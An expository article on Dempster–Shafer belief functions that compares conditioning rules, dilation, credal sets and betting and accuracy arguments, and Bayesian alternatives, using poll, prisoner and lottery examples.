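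The generalised rule can give different results depending on whether we update once or in stages. Suppose we learn that a randomly drawn voter chose neither c nor d. Updating the original function once gives a lower bound of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2 on the probability of a. Excluding d first and then updating the result to exclude c gives only (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5, which is correct but weaker than necessary. Fagin and Halpern show that successive updates can even depend on their order, whereas Dempster conditioning gives the same result in any order or in one step. Kłopotek (2018), in *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data*, considers this dependence on order a reason why the generalised rule is unsuitable for a standard method of computing with large networks of belief functions. For a small problem, one can avoid this by keeping the original function and conditioning it once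 on everything learned so far.

### Intervals that widen whatever happens

Before the jailer speaks, Adam's chance is exactly 1/3. Afterwards, under the generalised rule, it lies between 0 and 1/2, whichever name he hears. This is called dilation, which means that the interval for an event widens whatever one learns.

Gong and Meng also give an example with a poll. Voters answer two questions, whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump and whether they identify as Democrats or Republicans. Each of the four pairs of answers comes from 10% of voters. Another 20% answer only the first question, split equally between the candidates, and 20% answer only the second, split equally between the parties. The last 20% answer neither. Clinton's share is therefore between 30% and 70%. Her share among the supporters of either party has these limits:

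| Rule | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Dempster | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Geometric | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The interval is wide because the poll doesn't identify all the Democrats, so it contains less information about Clinton's share of their votes than about her share of the electorate. But her shares in the two parties cannot both be at the same extreme. If she has only a sixth of the Democrats' votes, the answers imply that she has at least half the Republicans' votes. Similarly, if x is Adam's chance after hearing Ben's name and y is his chance after hearing Carl's, then y = (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x), so if one is 1/2, the other is 0. Giving x and y separate intervals from 0 to 1/2 leaves out this connection.

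A rule that narrows the interval whatever happens is at least as puzzling as one that always widens it, since anyone sure to reach the narrower interval could have adopted it without waiting for the news. Gong and Meng call this contraction and show that the generalised rule never causes it. They also prove that if learning whether B has occurred dilates the interval for an event under Dempster conditioning, it must contract that interval under the geometric rule, and vice versa. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) likewise finds that the generalised rule cannot narrow an interval for every possible result of an experiment. In *Comment* (2021), Wheeler replies that an existing theory based on avoiding sure loss escapes all the anomalies Gong and Meng describe except dilation.

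Dilation does not make a belief function incompatible with the truth, but it can give information a negative value. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if Adam gets the pardon costs 30 cents. A maxmin decision maker buys it before the jailer speaks, because it is worth 33 cents. After either answer, the ticket may be worth nothing, so the same person declines it and passes up an expected profit of about 3 cents. The earlier result that new data never have a negative value therefore applied only to information about the probabilities themselves. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) studies decision makers who weigh good and bad cases instead of looking only at the worst. Whether information can have a negative value for them depends on their attitude to unknown probabilities. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which most participants who disliked unknown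 probabilities behaved as if information had a negative value.

### Ignorance that persists

If Bel(A) is 0 and Pl(A) is 1, then Bel(A ∩ B) and Bel(B∖A) are both 0 for every event B, so the generalised formulas still give 0 and 1 after we learn any B with positive belief. A completely vacuous function gives positive belief only to S. If we leave out the probabilities that make B impossible, as Halpern does, it also stays vacuous, except that it rules out the states outside B. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Rejoinder*, call this a "fatal attraction" and consider it as serious a flaw as sure loss, because many statisticians would like to begin without prior knowledge and learn from data. None of the three rules can both avoid sure loss and escape this state.

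Halpern illustrates the problem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. A sequence of 99 tosses with 66 heads is 2³³ (more than eight billion) times as probable if the chance is 2/3 as it is if the chance is 1/3. But after those tosses, the next toss still has a chance of heads of either 1/3 or 2/3, because each probability in the set is conditioned separately, without regard to how well it predicted the data.

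One response is to drop the probabilities that made B too unlikely. Halpern keeps only those that give B at least a fraction q of its highest possible probability. If q is one in a million, the tosses eliminate the chance of 1/3. Augustin and Schollmeyer propose the same rule and call it "soft revision". The rule is Dempster conditioning when q = 1 and becomes the generalised rule as q falls to 0. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) describes another family that includes both rules.

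But such a rule no longer guarantees compatibility. In the poll, q = 0.9 keeps only shares in which c has at most 10%. The upper limit for a is then 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, which again excludes the possible value of 0.875. Dropping probabilities makes sense when the data strongly favour some of them, as the 99 tosses do, but a single voter's choice is much weaker evidence.

### Focusing and revising

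Didier Dubois and Henri Prade distinguish two tasks that begin with learning that B has occurred. Focusing applies general knowledge to a case in which B holds, without changing that knowledge. Revising uses B to change the general knowledge itself. Augustin and Schollmeyer associate the generalised rule with focusing, and Dempster conditioning and the geometric rule with revising. The difference rarely matters for a single, fully known probability, because ordinary conditioning serves both purposes.

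The poll shows why someone might need both rules. Drawing a voter who did not choose c calls for focusing, because the electorate's votes have not changed and the question concerns only the people who voted for a or b. The generalised interval of 0.3 to 0.875 is correct in this case.

Now suppose c withdraws before the election and all voters still choose from the candidates they named. Those who said "b or c" must now vote for b, and the silent voters must choose a or b, so a gets between 30% and 70%. Dempster conditioning gives the same masses.

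The problematic shares from before, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for a, b and c, show how the tasks differ. All of c's 20% came from people who had said "b or c". If c withdraws, they vote for b, leaving a with 70% and b with 30%. Ordinary conditioning instead removes these people from the count, which raises a's share to 87.5%. Dempster conditioning handles the withdrawal correctly because the withdrawal changes the true shares in a way that ordinary conditioning does not describe.

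Sometimes the wording of the news leaves the task unclear. Gong and Meng discuss statistician Andrew Gelman's example in which a boxer fights a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. Nobody knows anything about the fighters' chances. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Under Dempster conditioning, the boxer's chance of having won becomes exactly 1/2. Under the generalised rule, it remains anywhere from 0 to 1, and the chance of heads dilates from 1/2 to the same interval.

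If the witness happened to see both events, the wide interval is reasonable, because the boxer may have been certain to win, in which case the coin must have landed heads. But if the witness means that the coin decided the fight, the boxer's chance of winning was the coin's chance of landing heads, and 1/2 is correct. Gong and Meng follow Shafer in asking for a "protocol", an account of what one could have learned as well as what one did learn. The three prisoners problem also requires a protocol, since Adam cannot interpret the name he hears without knowing how the jailer would have chosen between two true answers.

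## Comparison with sets of probabilities

Suppose a town has two districts. In the north, each of four candidates, a, b, c and d, gets a quarter of the vote. In the south, a and c get half each. Nobody knows how many voters live in each district, so the town's shares could be any weighted average of the two districts' shares. These possible shares form a well-defined set of probabilities, but no belief function has that set as its core.

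A credal set is a closed convex set of probabilities, meaning it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. The core of a belief function is always a credal set, so credal sets can express all the bounds that belief functions can, and many others.

### Coherent lower probabilities

A function L that gives each event a lower bound is a coherent lower probability if at least one probability satisfies all the bounds and every bound is exact:

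L(A) = min p(A), over all probabilities p with p(B) ≥ L(B) for every event B.

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, interprets these numbers without assuming a true probability. L(A) is a buying price, meaning that a person will pay any amount below L(A) dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if A occurs. The upper probability, 1 − L(not A), is the corresponding selling price, and the person makes no commitment at prices between the two. Walley considers it misleading to regard L(A) as a bound on an unknown probability, except in the special cases where such a probability exists.

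Both conditions in the definition have a counterpart in betting. *Constructing Lower Probabilities* (Wagner and Tonn, 2013) cites a 1981 result of Walley's that buying prices given by L avoid a sure loss exactly when some probability is at least as large as L on every event. The impossible report that none of the three candidates got more than 30% of the votes fails this test, because it gives each pair of candidates a lower bound of 0.7. Someone who buys a ticket on each of the three pairs at 70 cents spends $2.10. Each winning ticket pays $1, and a voter's choice belongs to exactly two pairs, so the buyer gets back $2.

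Prices can also avoid a sure loss and still be inexact. Suppose someone will pay 30 cents for a ticket on a and 30 cents for a ticket on b, but only 50 cents for a ticket on "a or b". The first two tickets together pay the same as the third, so this person is in effect willing to pay 60 cents for it. Walley's "natural extension" corrects the 50 cents to 60 by replacing each price with the highest one that the person's other commitments imply.

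Halpern gives a test for coherence, due to Anger and Lembcke, that is stated without probabilities. Suppose each state in A belongs to exactly m + n events in a list, and every other state belongs to exactly m. Then the lower bounds of the listed events must add up to at most m + n·L(A). This condition is necessary because the probabilities of the listed events under any p add up to m + n·p(A), and some p in the credal set has p(A) = L(A). Anger and Lembcke proved that it is also sufficient if L(S) = 1.

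Even coherent lower probabilities cannot express every credal set. In another of Halpern's examples, a bag holds 100 marbles, each red, blue or yellow. One person knows only that at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. Another knows only that there are as many blue marbles as yellow ones. Both have the same lower and upper bounds for every event, but their probabilities differ if they learn that a marble drawn from the bag is not red. The second person can then give blue a probability of exactly 1/2, while for the first it may be anything from 0 to 1. The first person's credal set is the core of a belief function with mass 1/2 on {red, blue} and 1/2 on {red, yellow}, and the second person's is a smaller set inside it.

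For this reason, Walley starts from prices for gambles, which may have any pattern of gains and losses. Prices for all gambles determine a credal set completely, but prices for tickets on events may not. For example, suppose a gamble pays a dollar if the marble is blue and costs a dollar if it is yellow. The second person knows that it is worth exactly nothing on average, while for the first it could be worth as little as −50 cents.

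### Opinions that no belief function can express

Halpern's example of a coherent lower probability that is not a belief function uses the same numbers as the two districts:

| Event | North | South | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| a or b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b or c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a, b or c | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

Taking weighted averages does not change these bounds, because an average lies between the numbers averaged. For the events ab and bc, the inequality of order 2 would require L(abc) to be at least L(ab) + L(bc) − L(b) = 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, but L(abc) is only 3/4.

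If a poll had produced these minimums, half the voters would have named sets inside ab and half would have named sets inside bc. No voter could belong to both groups, because nobody named b alone. The two groups would therefore include the whole electorate, and everyone would have ruled out d. But d has a quarter of the northern vote, so no poll could have produced these minimums. They fail even order 2, which the bounds from "no candidate above one half" satisfied.

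Walley mentions the more familiar case of two tosses of a fair coin with an unknown correlation. Each toss lands heads with probability 1/2. If the tosses always match, the chance of at least one head is only 1/2, and if they always differ, the chance of two heads is 0. The bounds again violate order 2, since 1/2 is less than 1/2 + 1/2 − 0. The same violation occurs whenever someone knows what percentage of a population belongs to each of two groups but not how much the groups overlap, unless one of the percentages is 0 or 100.

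A belief function therefore usually cannot represent exactly the set containing two forecasts and all the averages between them, which is a line segment. By the additivity of the core, each focal set with two states contributes a segment to the core, and each larger one contributes a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape. The core is a single segment only if all the mass that is not on single states lies on one pair, so the two forecasts must agree about every state except the two in that pair. The forecasts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) meet this condition, with mass 0.1 on bc. The forecasts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) differ on all three states. With only three states, their lower bounds still form a belief function, but its core also contains probabilities such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which do not lie between the two forecasts.

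Comparative judgements of probability can also be hard to represent with belief functions. In Walley's football example, the possible results are a win, a draw and a loss. The three judgements amount to a win having a probability of at most 1/2, a win being at least as probable as a draw, and a draw being at least as probable as a loss. The credal set is a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Its lower bounds have a Möbius weight of −1/12 on S, so they are not a belief function. The bounds also lose the judgement that a win is at least as probable as a draw, since they allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw.

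### What the restriction buys

Belief functions are easier to obtain than general credal sets. If past observations are incomplete, Walley suggests taking the relative frequency of each recorded set as its mass, as the poll does with voters' answers. No similar method produces the negative weights in the football example, because a relative frequency cannot be −1/12.

Eastwood and Yanushkevich (2020), in *Information Fusion on Belief Networks*, recommend belief functions as a form of credal set that often needs far fewer numbers than a list of corners. Suppose twenty states are split into ten separate pairs, and each pair has mass 0.1. Ten numbers describe this belief function, but its core has 2^10 = 1,024 corners, because each pair's mass can go entirely to either state.

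Calculations are also easier with belief functions than with arbitrary credal sets. Orderings of the states give the corners of a belief function's core, but they don't give the corners of the credal set for every coherent lower probability. The lowest average of a quantity over a core is a simple sum over the focal sets, while finding it over an arbitrary credal set usually means solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Standard methods handle moderate cases, but judgements of independence can make the constraints nonlinear, and large problems can become intractable.

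### Operations that leave the class

The intersection of two overlapping credal sets is a credal set, but the intersection of two cores need not be a core. Mixing likewise preserves credal sets but not always belief functions. Wagner and Tonn show that if the pollster has a belief function for each district and knows the districts' sizes, the weighted average is a belief function for the town. If the sizes are unknown, the lower bounds may not form a belief function, even when the pollster knows the exact shares in both districts, as a numerical example from Halpern shows. Generalised conditioning yields a belief function, though it can lose information.

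Imposing independence also leads outside the class of belief functions. Walley considers two witnesses who report unrelated events, and asks for the probability that both events occurred or neither did. Suppose each witness has a credibility of 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a lower bound of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because it counts only the case in which both reports are credible. The bound is 1/3 under Walley's own definition of independence, which requires that learning whether one event occurred would not change the lower and upper probabilities of the other. If we instead consider every probability that makes the events independent and gives each at least 1/2, the bound is 1/2. Neither of the last two models is a belief function, and both are more precise than the one from Dempster's rule.

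Dempster's rule can also be too precise. Eastwood and Yanushkevich require that a method of combining credal sets include every result obtainable by combining one member of each. They combine two probabilities by multiplying them state by state and rescaling. When Dempster's rule combines a vacuous belief function on two states with a probability of 1/2 for each, it returns 1/2 for each. But (0.9, 0.1) is compatible with the vacuous function, and combining it with (1/2, 1/2) gives (0.9, 0.1), which the rule excludes. The requirement makes sense only if the vacuous function stands for an unknown probability, because a function that stands for the absence of evidence should leave the other probability unchanged.

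General credal sets avoid such false precision, sometimes by giving no information at all. Walley discusses an example by Wilson and Moral, restated here in terms of birds. Suppose every penguin is a bird and at least 99.9% of birds can fly. The bounds on the probability that a penguin can fly are then 0 and 1. If we turn the two statements into belief functions, as expert systems did with rules about trains, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.999 that a penguin can fly. Walley defends the bounds of 0 and 1 because both statements are consistent with penguins being 0.1% of birds and none of them flying. A stronger conclusion requires a further assumption, such as that being a penguin makes no difference to whether a bird can fly.

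### Approximating from outside

When a coherent lower probability L is not a belief function, one can approximate it by a belief function Bel. Montes, Miranda and Vicig, in *Outer Approximations of Coherent Lower Probabilities Using Belief Functions*, require that Bel(A) never exceed L(A). The core of Bel then contains the credal set of L, so Bel is compatible with the true probability if that credal set contains it. Among the belief functions that meet this requirement, they choose one that minimises the total loss, the sum of L(A) − Bel(A) over all events A. This is a linear programme whose unknowns are the masses of Bel.

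For the football example, one solution is:

| Event | L | Weight | Bel | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| draw | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| win or draw | 2/3 | 1/12 | 7/12 | 0 |
| win or loss | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| draw or loss | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| any result | 1 | −1/12 | 1 | 0 |

Only the bound for "win or draw" has changed, by 1/12. No belief function can do better, because a non-negative mass on S requires the bounds on the three pairs to add up to at most 1 plus the sum of the bounds on the single results, and the original bounds exceed that limit by 1/12. But a loss can now have a probability of 5/12 instead of at most 1/3. If a win then has probability 1/3 and a draw 1/4, a loss is the most probable result, which contradicts the opinion we started with.

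The best approximation need not be unique. In the football example, we could divide the loss of 1/12 among the pairs in other ways. Montes and colleagues give an example with four states in which two different belief functions, and every average of the two, have the minimum total loss of 0.3. Neither belief function keeps the exact bound of 0.4 for one pair of states, and requiring that bound raises the total loss to 0.5. A capacity of order 2 reduces the loss to 0.2 in the same example. The best approximations of order 2 also always keep the exact bounds for single states. Montes and colleagues still see a reason to prefer belief functions, because they have a clear interpretation in terms of evidence and multivalued mappings, whereas order 2 has no compelling interpretation.

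### Belief functions in credal networks

Some who replied to Pearl's criticism treated belief functions as a computationally simple way to approximate calculations with probability intervals. Pearl thought this might be a promising new role and wanted to know when the simplicity would justify the loss of precision. In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) measured that loss for a simple class of models.

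A Bayesian network breaks a large probability model into small parts, each giving the probabilities of one variable for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. A credal network replaces these exact probabilities with credal sets. Exact bounds are hard to compute for many networks but easy for chains, in which each variable influences only the next. Sangalli and colleagues studied chains, so they could check the approximations against the exact bounds.

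In one example, someone draws a ball from an urn and then tosses a coin chosen according to the ball's colour. The number of balls of each colour and the bias of each coin are known only within limits. The exact lower bound on the probability of heads is 0.328. Turning the limits into masses and combining them by Dempster's rule gives 0.253, or 0.286 with masses chosen specially for this question.

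The method loses precision when mass is assigned to a set such as "red or green". Suppose the red coin lands heads with probability at least 0.8 and the green coin with probability at least 0.6. However this mass divides between the colours, the chance of heads is at least 0.6, but the belief-function calculation multiplies the two numbers and counts only 0.48. The same problem occurs in Pearl's example of a passenger and an unidentified train, where the calculation gives a belief of 0.63 instead of 0.7.

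A bad choice of masses can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are four colours, each with a share between 0.2 and 0.3, and the lower chances of the outcome are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Masses of 0.2 on each colour and 0.1 on each of two pairs, the first two colours and the last two, reproduce the limits on every colour. But they give a lower bound of 0.56 instead of the true 0.52, because the limits allow the first two colours a combined share of 0.6 and these masses allow only 0.5. Sangalli and colleagues found a standard choice of masses for which the calculated interval always contains the exact one. When the original limits rule out this choice, they widen the limits until it works.

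They then generated chains at random. After one step, their intervals were on average 19% wider than the exact ones for variables with two values and 60% wider for variables with eight. Tailoring the masses to each question reduced the 60% to 32%. Further along the chain, the intervals settled at about 40% too wide for two values, but were about twice the exact width for five. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the method is often too imprecise to be useful, except with two-valued variables or tailored masses. It remains unknown whether these exceptions extend to more complicated networks, where a fast approximation would be more useful.

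### Walley's bet

Walley accepts belief functions as one kind of coherent lower probability. His main objection is to Dempster's rule, and he illustrates it with a number from 1 to 10,000. A fair lottery produces the number with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 it is a "gross error", produced by a process about which nothing else is known. The belief function puts a mass of 0.99/10,000 on each outcome in which the lottery produces a particular number, and a mass of 0.01 on the set of all outcomes in which the number is an error.

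Now someone observes the number, say 7. Only one ten-thousandth of the lottery's mass is consistent with 7, but the whole mass of 0.01 is, because an error could have produced any number. Dempster conditioning therefore makes the probability of the lottery

(0.99/10,000) / (0.99/10,000 + 0.01) = 99/10,099,

or just under 1%. The result is the same for every other number. A person who was 99% sure of the lottery becomes 99% sure of an error, whatever the number turns out to be.

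An opponent who knows this can sell the person a ticket for 98 cents before the draw that pays a dollar if the lottery produces the number, then buy it back afterwards for 2 cents. The person is certain to lose 96 cents. The three prisoners problem led to the same kind of sure loss, but of only 5 cents. The rule treats the mass of 0.01 as if an error would always have produced the number actually observed. That could be true of 7 but not of all 10,000 numbers. The generalised rule gives a range from just under 1% to 100%, so the person has no reason to sell the ticket for 2 cents.

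The argument assumes that belief and plausibility are prices at which the person will buy and sell. It also assumes that the person will adopt the prices Dempster's rule gives after the observation, that the opponent knows this in advance, and that the person is willing to take both bets. It does not require the lottery to have a true probability.

Defenders of belief functions reject the first premise. In *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, Giang and Shenoy (2012) argue that Walley had no justification for treating belief and plausibility as lower and upper betting rates. They work with a family of belief functions that Walley (1987) identified in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, while studying which representations of statistical evidence agree with Bayes's rule. Walley also concluded there that Dempster's rule was generally unsuitable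 for combining independent observations. Giang and Shenoy propose a different decision theory for these functions, in which a person prices bets on an unknown quantity as if starting from a prior probability that can vary with the observation.

*A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) gives another way to avoid this problem. One can interpret degrees of belief as odds at which one offers to bet, or as a judgment that no strategy for exploiting such offers will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Ordinary probabilities allow both interpretations, but Dempster–Shafer degrees of belief allow only the second, which can also justify Dempster's rule. Under the second interpretation, holding the beliefs does not mean offering to sell the ticket for 2 cents.

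Walley replies that beliefs must have some consequences for action to have a clear practical meaning. He adds that Shafer's coded messages already supply betting rates, because the codes have known chances and the beliefs are derived from them. In the lottery example, 0.99 is a known chance, so the first bet is hard to object to on any reading. A defender has to refuse the second bet, and therefore needs some guide to action other than the updated belief of just under 0.01. This is especially awkward for anyone who, like Smets, bets according to pignistic probabilities, because those are also 0.99 before the draw and just under 0.01 after it.

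## Comparison with a single Bayesian probability

The contrast with Bayesian probability is sharpest when there is no evidence. Shafer's example is whether there is life around Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about this might distinguish two possibilities, "life" and "no life", and give each a probability of 1/2. If the same person then splits "no life" into "planets without life" and "no planets", and again treats all the possibilities equally, the probability of life falls to 1/3. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) points out that the two assignments are inconsistent, although the person has learned nothing in between. The vacuous belief function gives life a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 under either division.

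The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose we know only that a square's side is at most one metre. If every length is equally probable, the side is shorter than half a metre with probability 1/2, but if every area is equally probable, that probability is 1/4. *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, a 1978 paper, calls this a Bayesian "quandary over how to represent ignorance".

The choice of division can also change decisions. In an example from Denœux, an investor compares several shares under three economic scenarios. One share would pay 22, 76 or 25, and another 49, 70 or 2. If the scenarios are equally probable, the first share is the best, with an average of 41 against about 40.3 for the second. If the investor instead splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and gives the four resulting scenarios equal probabilities, the averages become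 36.25 and 42.5, and the second share is the best. If the investor then learns that Mars is lifeless, the first share is the best again.

### The Bayesian replies

The rules of probability don't require equal probabilities. A Bayesian can assign 0.1 to life around Sirius, 0.5 to planets without life and 0.4 to no planets, and the probability of life stays 0.1 however we divide the remaining possibilities. The contradiction comes from treating the listed possibilities equally, not from additivity. This reply is correct, but it doesn't explain how to choose 0.1 without evidence.

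Bayesians can also distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence by how a probability responds to new data. Consider one coin that is known to be fair and another for which every bias is equally probable. The probability of heads is 1/2 for both. After nine heads in ten tosses, it is still 1/2 for the first coin but 10/12 for the second. So one number does not describe a Bayesian's whole state of opinion. But the 10/12 depends on treating every bias as equally probable, which is the kind of choice that caused the trouble with the square.

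Such choices can matter in court. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* discusses a crime on an island where one of the inhabitants must be guilty. The usual Bayesian analysis starts with equal probabilities. The paper's alternative gives belief 1 to the whole population and 0 to each inhabitant. Suppose there are 101 inhabitants, and each has some trait with a chance of 1%, independently of the others and of guilt. A trace shows that the culprit has the trait, and so does a suspect. On average, one of the other 100 inhabitants has it too, and the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of guilt of

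1 / (1 + 100 × 0.01) = 0.5.

Dempster conditioning from the vacuous starting point gives guilt a plausibility of 1 and a belief of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which is the chance that nobody else has the trait. The paper uses this conditioning even though it rejects Dempster's rule for combining evidence. The belief measures how far the trait proves guilt. It is not a lower bound on the posterior probability for every prior, since someone who began almost certain that the suspect was abroad would end with a much smaller probability of guilt.

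A further reply is that decisions need one number. Dempster himself wrote in his foreword to Shafer's 1976 book that a statistician must be ready to "upgrade his vaguer forms of belief into precisely additive probabilities" (quoted in Denœux and Shenoy, 2020, *An interval-valued utility theory for decision making with Dempster-Shafer belief functions*).

Wakker (1999), in *Dempster-Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance*, identifies the step at which the Bayesian and belief-function approaches differ. For a voter drawn at random from the poll, both give a probability of 0.2 to the answer "a or b". A Bayesian then assigns a probability that someone who gives this answer will choose a. Doing this for every answer amounts to choosing an allocation, so a Bayesian who accepts the poll's percentages arrives at one member of the core. Someone who uses the belief function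 does not assign these further probabilities, and the betting argument is supposed to show that leaving them out is irrational.

### The betting argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to an essay by Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it into a theorem about a game, which Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, describe. A bookmaker announces a price qᵢ for a ticket that pays a dollar if event Aᵢ occurs. A gambler then chooses how many tickets sᵢ to buy on each event. A negative number means that the gambler sells tickets to the bookmaker at the same price. The bookmaker's gain is

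Σ sᵢ (qᵢ − vᵢ),

where vᵢ is 1 if Aᵢ occurs and 0 if it does not. The prices are coherent if no choice of tickets gives the bookmaker a loss in every state. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they agree with some probability.

The beliefs from the poll fail this test. At those prices, the gambler buys a ticket on a for 30 cents and one on b for 10 cents, and sells the bookmaker a ticket on "a or b" for 60 cents. The payments on the tickets cancel no matter whom the voter chose, so the gambler keeps 20 cents.

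The argument assumes that a degree of belief is a price for bets, which Shafer denies. It also assumes that the bookmaker will accept any combination of bets, of any size. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, note that under this assumption someone who would risk one euro on an event must also be willing to risk a million. One can restrict the argument to small stakes, so the size of the bets is not its weakest point.

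The most important assumption is that the bookmaker buys and sells at the same price. Nobody has to do this. Someone with the poll can use separate prices, as Walley does, and buy a ticket on a for 30 cents but sell one for 70. In general, if a person buys tickets at Bel(A) and sells them at Pl(A), every purchase and sale has an expected gain of at least zero under any probability in the core, so no combination of these bets can lose money in every state.

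The core of a belief function is never empty, so the betting argument gives no reason to reject belief functions if buying and selling prices may differ. If they must be equal, prices must be additive. For events A and B with no state in common, a ticket on "A or B" pays the same as a ticket on A and a ticket on B together. A coherent person will buy the pair for at least the sum of the two buying prices and sell it for no more than the sum of the two selling prices. When buying and selling prices are equal, these sums are the same, so the price of "A or B" must equal the price of A plus the price of B.

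The protection from sure loss covers only bets made at the same time. Walley's lottery example shows that bets made before and after Dempster conditioning can together produce a sure loss.

A person who keeps two prices can also miss a certain profit. Suppose someone offers them the bookmaker's two 45-cent tickets, on a and on "b or c", one after the other and without warning. If they pay at most 30 cents for either ticket, they decline both, although the pair would have cost 90 cents and paid a dollar for certain. Under any probability, at least one of the tickets is worth 50 cents or more, so a Bayesian would have bought at least one. If both offers are open together, the person with two prices buys the pair.

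### Bets that may never be fully settled

De Finetti's game also assumes that everyone eventually learns whether each event occurred. That is doubtful for a bet on whether there is life near Sirius. A telescope might someday detect life, but perhaps no observation could prove that there is none.

In 1989 Jaffray changed the betting game so that, when the time comes to pay, the players may know only that the true state lies in some set B. A ticket on A then pays a dollar if B lies inside A, and nothing otherwise. The bookmaker still buys and sells each ticket at a single price. Jaffray proved that the bookmaker avoids a sure loss exactly when the prices agree with a belief function.

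The theorem has the same basis as de Finetti's. Each set B that the players might learn determines what every ticket pays. No combination of tickets loses money for every B if and only if the prices are a weighted average of these possible payments. Let m(B) be the weight of B in this average. The price of a ticket on A is then the total weight of the sets B contained in A, which is Bel(A).

The poll shows how this rescues the bookmaker. Suppose the tickets pay according to the answer of a voter drawn at random, not according to the vote. The gambler buys tickets on a and b and sells one on "a or b", as before, and starts with a profit of 20 cents. If the voter's answer is "a or b", the gambler must now pay a dollar on the ticket sold and receives nothing on the other two. This happens with probability 0.2. Under any other answer the payments cancel out or are all zero, so the gambler's average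 profit is

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0.

A Bayesian can accept all of this, because the price of 30 cents is an ordinary probability that the answer will establish a. Pearl understood belief functions in this way. Jaffray's theorem therefore justifies non-additive prices for tickets that pay if a proposition is proved, but it gives no reason to use the same prices for tickets that pay if the proposition is true.

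Kerkvliet and Meester return to bets on the truth and, like Walley, treat beliefs as buying prices. If all we know is that the true state lies in E, a bet guarantees only the smallest amount it pays in E. They also require that if the guaranteed payments of the bets in one collection add up to at least as much as those in another for every possible E, then so do the buying prices. They proved that coherent buying prices for tickets satisfy this requirement exactly when they form a belief function.

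Their example of coherent prices that fail the requirement has the same structure as the town with two districts of unknown size. Suppose one pair of tickets there is on "a or b" and "b or c", and a second pair is on "a, b or c" and b. Whatever set we know the voter's choice lies in, the second pair has at least as many tickets that are sure to pay as the first, and sometimes more. If we know only that the voter chose a or c, for instance, neither ticket in the first pair is sure to pay, but the "a, b or c" ticket in the second pair is. Yet the town's lower bounds give a price of 100 cents for the first pair and 75 for the second.

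Kerkvliet and Meester consider the requirement very reasonable, but concede that anything beyond avoiding a sure loss is open to debate. The person pricing tickets for the two districts does not face a sure loss, and the prices follow from the known vote shares. The theorem identifies the extra condition that separates belief functions from other coherent lower probabilities, but it does not show that everyone should accept that condition.

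### Accuracy

Some philosophers defend additivity without mentioning bets. They measure the error of a degree of belief by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The poll gives belief 0.3 to a and 0.3 to "b or c". Whichever occurs, the total error is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Giving 0.5 to each possibility would have produced an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whichever was true. For any beliefs that are not additive, a single probability function is closer to the truth in every state.

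The argument works against someone who offers 0.3 as an estimate of the truth, but not against someone who offers it as a lower bound or as the chance that a message proves something. If we score a belief by its distance from 1 when the evidence establishes the event and from 0 when it does not, the same geometric argument supports belief functions. The possible targets are then the payments in Jaffray's game, and the weighted averages of these payments are the belief functions.

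### Turning a belief function into one probability

Anyone who needs a single probability can compute one from the masses. Smets's pignistic probability divides each mass equally among the states in its focal set:

p(x) = Σ m(B)/|B|, summed over all B that contain x.

For the poll, this gives about 0.467 for a, 0.367 for b and 0.167 for c, the same shares found earlier by averaging over all orderings. It is always compatible with the belief function because it is an equal allocation.

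Smets argues for this formula by supposing that a coin toss decides which of two belief functions applies. Converting their average to a probability should then give the average of the two converted probabilities. This condition reduces the problem to belief functions with a single focal set. If the states in that set are to be treated alike, each must get an equal share of the probability.

A rival method divides the plausibility of each state by the sum of the plausibilities of all states. In the poll, the plausibilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, so a and b get about 0.389 each and c gets 0.222. These numbers happen to be compatible with the poll, although a no longer leads b. In other cases the result is incompatible. If half the voters say "a" and half say "b or c", every candidate has plausibility 0.5, so normalising gives each of them 1/3, even though a is certain to get exactly half the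 vote. The pignistic probability gives 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c.

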